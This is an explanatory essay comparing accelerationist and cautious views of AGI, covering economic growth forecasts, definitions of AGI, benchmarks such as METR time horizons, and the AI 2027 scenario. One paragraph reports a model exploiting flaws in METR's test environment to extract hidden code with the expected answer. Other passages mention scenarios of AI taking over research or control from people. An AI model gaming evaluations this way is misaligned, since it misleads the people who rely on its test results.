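# Accelerationist and Cautious Views of AGI and Its Promised Economic Transformation

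## What do accelerationists and cautious thinkers disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Many AI developers and investors predict that AGI will change medicine, science, energy supply and living standards far faster than steam power, electricity or computers did. Accelerationists share that expectation and want AI developed quickly, with few restraints. Cautious thinkers include sceptics, who doubt that the change will be as large or come as soon as promised, and safety advocates, who expect powerful AI and want its developers to slow down or meet safety conditions first.

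Two forecasts from 2026 show how far apart they are. In February Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI may bring economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. In June Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026). Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in the higher number, which Acemoglu does not share, though Acemoglu's estimate fits the scepticism about automation he has expressed for decades.

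### What the growth figures measure

Amodei's figure is a rate per year and Acemoglu's is a total for ten years. They also measure different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. In the United States GDP per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Total GDP has grown faster than that, because the population has grown as well. An economy can grow because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of both. Total factor productivity (TFP) captures that last source: it is output per combined unit of labour and capital, a rough gauge of technology and efficiency. Economists usually do the bookkeeping like this, with rounded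 weights for a rich country:

GDP growth ≈ TFP growth + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labour

If TFP rises by 0.7 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 0.5 percent, GDP grows by 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2 percent.

Acemoglu expects GDP to gain somewhat more than TFP, 1 to 1.5 percent over the decade, since firms buy more equipment once equipment becomes more productive. That is little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Specialists also confuse totals with yearly rates. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Anton Shenk of the research organisation RAND collected forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth. He describes a 25-fold difference between a slightly higher version of Acemoglu's TFP estimate, 0.71 percent, and a scenario of 18 percent by the economist Anton Korinek. The yearly difference is actually about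 250-fold, because the 0.71 percent is spread over ten years while the 18 percent is for a single year.

Compounding widens it further. An economy that grows at a rate g for ten years ends up (1 + g)¹⁰ times its original size, so for growth of 2, 5, 15 and 30 percent:

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.2  1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6  1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.0  1.30¹⁰ ≈ 13.8

*AI and Future Growth* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, puts US output in 2026 at about $32 trillion. Ten years of growth at those four rates would raise it to about $39 trillion, $52 trillion, $129 trillion or $441 trillion in today's prices. Forecasters often use 30 percent a year as the threshold for explosive growth.

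No rich country has come near the upper figures. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu disagreed about what to make of that. Besiroglu pointed out that China, South Korea and Singapore, among others, had reached double-digit growth, though they did so while catching up with richer economies. Clancy calculated that growing 20 percent a year for a decade would fit about 90 years of progress at the normal pace into ten, historically enough to go from covered wagons to rockets. Even the lower figures would mean a great deal of money. The most optimistic scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth, which would add $416 billion to US output in a single year.

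Economists usually class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most of the economy and sets off further inventions in many industries. Electricity is the standard example, and it spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity overtook steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy only in 1920, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* recounts. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to train them, and most proposals to slow AI down are aimed at them.

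### Forecasts and preferences

Accelerationists and cautious thinkers disagree about a forecast, which is how large the change from AGI will be and how soon it will come, and about a policy, which is how fast anyone should build the technology. A person's answer to one question does not settle the other, though people often treat the two disputes as one.

Better evidence about what AI can do would not settle the whole disagreement, because people also differ over how much it will raise growth and how soon. Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI, predicted on 24 December 2025 that US growth would reach double digits within 12 to 18 months,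 ForkLog reported. That window opens in late December 2026. Clancy and Besiroglu differed even after agreeing to assume AI that could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu gave a 65 percent chance of explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent.

Crossing the forecast with the preference about speed gives four positions, and each has a well-known holder.

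| | Build quickly, with few restraints | Slow down, or build only under conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects enormous change** | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist: AI and cheap energy will bring unprecedented abundance, and regulation stands in the way | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer: signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree on a safe way to build it |
| **Expects modest or slow change** | Tyler Cowen, economist: AI will lift US growth from about 2 to 2.5 percent a year, and the country needs that growth | Daron Acemoglu, economist: AI will add about 0.55 percent to productivity in a decade; signed the same call as Hinton |

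The table's columns simplify more than its rows do. Cowen is in the left column because he leans accelerationist, though he doesn't belong to any accelerationist movement. "Conditions" can mean anything from safety tests to a global ban.

### Where accelerationism comes from

The word "accelerationism" is older than the argument about AI and has had several incompatible meanings. Roger Zelazny used it in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light*. In 2010 the scholar Benjamin Noys used it to criticise French philosophers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) had suggested that the revolutionary path might lie in pushing market forces further instead of withdrawing from them. In the 1990s Nick Land and colleagues at the University of Warwick developed this idea, imagining a capitalism that would keep revolutionising itself until artificial intelligence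 surpassed and eliminated humanity. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version, in which society uses capitalist technology, including automation, to get past capitalism. Far-right extremists use the word for violence intended to bring about social collapse, a meaning unrelated to AI policy.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began with a newsletter that four pseudonymous Twitter users published in May 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause human extinction. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that one of the four, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

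Verdon and the other founders start from thermodynamics. The universe tends towards greater entropy, roughly disorder, and living things speed this up by using energy. They conclude that civilisation should spread and consume ever more energy, and they measure its progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. They see AGI as the means of climbing it. Their policies do not depend on this physics. They oppose regulation and want many AGIs to compete in a market, which they believe would restrain the systems better than a government could. They generally regard the risk of extinction as negligible and call people who disagree "doomers" or "decels".

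The cosmology is weakest where it moves from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to want, since a physical tendency gives no one a duty to speed it up. Critics at the time mostly objected to the consequences. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 against bringing the "move fast and break things" attitude to AI. The journalist Ellen Huet found it unsettling that Verdon could contemplate AI replacing humans as the dominant species.

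Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reached similar conclusions through more conventional economics in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. He argues that a strong society needs economic growth and that technology is the only dependable source of it, because population growth is slowing and natural resources are limited. He says free markets guide technology best because they draw on local knowledge that no central planner has. He expects intelligence and energy to then reinforce each other until people can meet their needs at very little cost. He rejects a universal basic income because he expects technology to create more meaningful work, and he lists sustainability among the enemies of progress. His firm invests in technology companies, so it stands to gain from the light regulation he recommends.

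The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 percent of the roughly 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto but objected to its treatment of existential risk. The physicist Mark Buchanan, himself a techno-optimist, replied that every technology has consequences that people have to deal with. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "We believe" and compared the text to a religious creed. Silver's and Buchanan's objections are the strongest, because they accept technology's record and deny only that it justifies abandoning restraint. The gains Andreessen celebrates came in countries that also licensed medicines and inspected aircraft.

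*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its accelerationist argument on simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises growth tenfold or more. AI would then drive nearly all improvement in living standards, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology as a whole. The essay compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. That comparison is only as good as the growth models behind it, and it assumes that AI's dangers are of the same kind as electricity's, which safety advocates deny.

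### Sceptics and safety advocates

People can doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly without being pessimistic about the technology. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) estimated that AI would raise growth by half a percentage point a year. He called the figure "very much a guess" and said it did not come from pessimism about the models. He thinks the people and institutions around the technology set the pace. An extra half point a year would still leave the economy about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and about 16 percent larger after thirty. Cowen told the AI company Sana Labs that growth of 2.5 percent would be enough to fix the US budget deficit, which is a reason to want AI even on a modest forecast.

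Acemoglu makes a similarly low forecast but wants much more intervention. He thinks huge productivity gains would require something close to AGI, and he doubts that AGI is near. In the meantime, he worries about workers being displaced, rising inequality and the power of a few large companies. He wants global rules that include China, and in a July 2026 statement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab he spoke of an "urgent need to redirect AI" for the benefit of workers and society.

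Acemoglu also signed an October 2025 appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement on how to build it safely. The other signers included Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Business Today's *'Father of AI' Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025). Acemoglu's signature is consistent with his forecast, since someone who thinks superintelligence is far away gives up little by agreeing to forbid it.

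Safety advocates who expect AGI soon want to slow down because they believe the forecasts of enormous change, and some of them invest accordingly. A columnist for the newsletter Slow Boring recalled that safety-minded acquaintances had given mostly bullish financial advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic, or betting on a steep rise in the stock market.

Amodei does not fit neatly into either camp. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could be one to two years away, but might take much longer. He asks for voluntary safeguards and limited laws, with stronger laws only if the evidence of danger grows. He also criticises "doomerism", and Anthropic, which he leads, continues to build frontier models.

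In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Collison (2025) raised the accelerationist objection. He asked Amodei whether, with 10 percent growth possible, the biggest risk was that bad regulation would slow AI and deprive people of its benefits. Amodei answered that he understood the stakes because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later.

The size of that cost depends on the forecast. Suppose a pause keeps growth at 2 percent for one year, after which AI raises it to 15 percent. After ten years the economy is 3.6 times its original size, instead of 4.0 times without the pause, a loss of about 11 percent of that year's output. If AI raises growth only to Cowen's 2.5 percent, the same pause costs about half a percent. Higher forecasts make delay more expensive, but they also imply machines powerful enough to do great harm, and these figures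 leave out any harm the pause might prevent. This is why the 2026 argument over pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve, is sharpest among people who agree that the change will be enormous.

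## What counts as AGI, and does the definition change the forecast?

People who forecast AGI often define it differently. Some mean a system that can do most paid work, others a system with the mental abilities of an educated adult, and others any AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Switching between these definitions can move a forecaster's expected date by decades, even without new evidence about AI.

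### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't exclude physical work, and it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. An AI that could do every desk job but no manual one might therefore qualify as AGI in a country where most work is office work but not in one where most work is farming. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable also depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward.

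Surveys of AI researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has at least two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, uses two. In one place it defines HLMI as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, and in another as machines that outperform humans at every task, which is much harder to meet.

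*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, deliberately leaving out physical skills. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. The paper groups these abilities into ten areas worth 10 percent each, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI. It grades two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

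| Area (maximum 10 percent each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage, meaning that neither could learn something new in use and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can therefore mislead, since a system could score 90 percent overall with nothing for storage and still have a kind of amnesia. The theory predates the dispute about AGI, so there is little reason to suspect that it was designed to reach a particular verdict, but the researchers chose the equal weights themselves, as *Definitional alignment before capability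 alignment* (2026) points out.

The method of adding up matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recombines the same scores using different kinds of average. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each as a fraction of its maximum, the general formula is:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 percent. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores. At p = 0.5 GPT-5 gets about 49 percent, and as p approaches 0 its score falls to zero, because a zero in any one area then makes the overall score zero. Choosing p means deciding how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

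Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework defines several levels instead of a single threshold. It rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can handle. AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, ranks near the top for performance but counts as narrow. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. General systems of 2024 were "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

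*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean the "Competent" level but describes that level as the median human's, which is easier to reach than the median skilled adult's. A model can do accounts better than the median person and still do them worse than the median accountant.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently.

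Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate that into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Nobody can tell whether a system qualifies just by examining it, because a brilliant system that no one uses would not meet the definition, while a set of narrow systems might.

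Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and can run as millions of copies. It does not need a body, though he expects it to control robots and laboratory equipment.

The loosest definition of AGI requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things no one had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas defended this view again in September 2026, speaking to Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He described the first large language models as general, though barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow.

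### How the models of late 2026 measure up

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models of late 2026. They and related unreleased models are far better at mathematics than almost everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century problem.

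Astra also learns unfamiliar games quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle environments without instructions, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 99.9 percent when the testers let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. With only its own written notes, it scored 62.7 percent.

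Paid work is harder for AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, and the data company Scale AI run the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI models on 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average, and professionals judged whether the models' results were as good as the freelancer's. The best model succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, on 15.8 percent in July 2026. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent and Astra 20.8 percent by 10 November.

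Models do well at sound effects, logos and reports but badly at work in which many files must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house. The index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and jobs that last months. Brand and Burnham (2026) had already cautioned in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not show that AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained.

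In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Definition | Met in late 2026? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | Models handle an open-ended range of requests |
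| ARC Prize | Partly | Astra learns new games efficiently, but the games have fixed rules and goals |
| "Competent" in Levels of AGI | Partly | Models beat the median person at many tasks; Genewein and colleagues judge them "not yet general enough" |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Partly | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no comparable discoveries in most other fields |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Weak long-term learning; a zero for storage would limit the total to 90 percent |
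| OpenAI's charter | No | Under half of a selection of remote freelance projects, and little physical work |
| Transformative AI | No | No economy's growth has sped up tenfold |

Models don't yet meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but that may change, at least for computer work. Their score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, about four doublings, in about thirteen months. The last projects may be the hardest, though, and the score can't keep doubling as it nears 100 percent.

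### Who says AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra's release as the start of the "AGI era" and added that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither gave a definition or a test. Both profit when customers believe them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that AGI was "sort of" here or at least close. He also called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with that description but said the term still mattered to a company that has to keep raising money.

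The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, also concludes that AGI has arrived, but only by using a weaker definition. Its first stage of AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision, and such a system would count as narrow under most of the definitions above. Musk went furthest, declaring on 22 November, in an exchange about the Riemann hypothesis, that superintelligence had arrived.

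The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, whose company is pursuing a different approach to AI, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good objection to Musk and, if AGI has to do physical work, to Brockman, but not to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skills. Walsh said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Ben Goertzel, who helped build a community around AGI when the idea was unfashionable, said that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Hassabis said in October that AGI was still two to three years away, though he acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and the public take it seriously.

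### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI affected Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The licence covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a strong reason to object.

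The two companies reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. It is at least measurable, unlike the charter's wording.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including post-AGI models. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, but in April 2026 the companies removed that link too. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive, and the revenue-share payments continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a total cap. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft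 rewrite their deal* that the AGI clause was gone. Brockman's announcement of the AGI era four months later therefore did not affect the companies' agreement.

### Is the term too vague to test?

Sceptics say "AGI" has too many meanings to support a scientific claim. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from human-level intelligence to AI that outperforms the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Johnson asks which humans a system has to beat, at what, and with which tools. She argues that without a stable answer, no benchmark score can settle whether Astra is AGI.

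The threshold for AGI has also moved in both directions. Musser recalls that researchers used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, as they did with chess and Go, and that the leading AI companies now try to erase it. ARC Prize's test shows how hard it is to keep a threshold fixed. In April 2026, its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI did not exist. Astra closed that gap in September, but ARC Prize still said AGI had not been reached. This was consistent with its original warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but it also means the test could only provide evidence against AGI.

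Tests can overstate or understate a system's abilities. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's nonverbal cues. A capable system can also fail because the test does not suit it, and Astra's two scores on the same puzzles suggest how much the set-up matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people reliably enough.

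Forecasters can do without the term "AGI" by predicting specific capabilities instead. Hendrycks and colleagues list systems that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can do all AI research without people, and AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than human workers. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten substantially different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Sarma and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already tie safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities.

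One forecast of this kind can already be checked. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. Someone could still object that Alpöge worked on the proof alongside Claude, but that is a much narrower dispute than one about the nature of intelligence.

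### How far the definition moves the date

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capable system first exists from when firms use it widely and when its effects appear in productivity or employment. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions as well as the difference in definition.

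The definition also affects policy. In 2024 war games, participants recommended very different measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have. Even if people agreed on a definition, they would still disagree about timing. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

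## When might AGI arrive, and how reliable are the dates?

Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by surveying AI researchers, extending a measured trend in what AI can do, or modeling how much AI speeds up AI research. The dates they have published since 2023 range from 2027 to 2116.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The median estimate was an even chance by 2047. According to Sarma and colleagues, a survey one year earlier had given 2060. Over the same year, the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Since the first median moved 13 years in one year, the respondents to both surveys probably did not know the date well. Asking the same question in a different form can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

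The researchers answered before the systems of 2025 and 2026 existed, so the survey mainly records what the field thought in 2023, though it was still the most recent large one in early 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that scores people's published predictions, have shortened their timelines much more. Their expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025, even under definitions that include robotics. Some leaders of frontier AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). This is a company's goal for its own product, and such goals also attract investors.

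Nobody can yet tell which forecasters deserve the most weight, because AGI has not arrived and most of their questions remain open.

### Extending a measured trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the trend that forecasters use most, which tracks a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though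 it usually works several times faster than the person.

The longest horizon that METR has published on its current set of 228 tasks belongs to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives it about 17.4 hours at 50 percent success and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. Since 2023 the 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 129 days. If that continues, the date at which AI reaches a given task length is:

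date = April 2026 + doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ 17.4 hours)

Going from 17.4 hours to a working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year, takes 3.26 doublings. At 129 days each, they take 421 days and end in June 2027. Reaching a full working year takes 6.85 doublings from 17.4 hours, which end in September 2028.

The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 but only 89 days for those since 2024.

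| Doubling time | AI reaches a working month | AI reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 129 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | January 2028 | December 2029 |

These dates are for tasks that AI completes half the time. Requiring 80 percent reliability lowers the starting value to 3.1 hours and adds ten and a half months to both dates in the middle row. Making the target ten times longer adds about 14 months. The starting value is also uncertain, since METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The low end would move the dates in the middle row four months later, and the high end would move them seven months earlier.

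It is harder to say what length of task would amount to AGI. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that the people it times are new to each project. A one-month horizon would mean that AI could complete, with a 50% success rate, well-defined software projects that take a skilled freelancer a month. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that many people who share the chart take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

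METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. Only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five by January and relied on estimates for the others. In 2025 *How to game the METR plot* criticised people for drawing large conclusions from 14 samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from that year, solved about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours.

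Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment, in one case to extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. At 129 days per doubling, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than a year and a half of progress.

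The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift a forecast by about five months.

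Recent forecasts from this trend have tended to be too cautious. On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Anthropic released a model with a horizon of about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Mythos Preview reached the lower end of her range in April.

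### AI 2027 and models of faster research

The table assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time should shrink if AI helps researchers build better AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. AI then reaches a horizon of one working year in January 2028 instead of September, and the horizon becomes infinite in October 2029. No real process becomes infinite, so the model must fail at some point, but a modest assumption about feedback is enough to change the forecast from a steady trend to a sudden leap.

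The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In its scenario, AI surpasses every human programmer by early 2027, takes over AI research within months, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which people slow AI development and keep control.

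Some of its predictions were for dates that have now passed. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread started by tdo, readers compared them with that summer's models. The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best models scored about 75. One of its curves put the 80 percent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. On METR's later figures, the best model at the end of that year reached about 66 minutes, and Mythos Preview was still short of four hours in April 2026.

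The *AI 2027* group moved its dates back by several years during 2025, then brought them forward again in November 2026, after METR reported that AI research at Anthropic had sped up to about twice its earlier pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts that speed-up several months ahead of the group's scenario, so AI has run behind the scenario on task length but ahead of it on the pace of research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he disagrees with the group's view that AI able to do all AI research is likely to arrive in 2027, though he puts the chance not far below 50 percent. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI with human feedback, said that AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

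In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 percent per point. They call the calculation rough and say the gain has been rising, so their result does not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

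### Has AI already sped up AI research?

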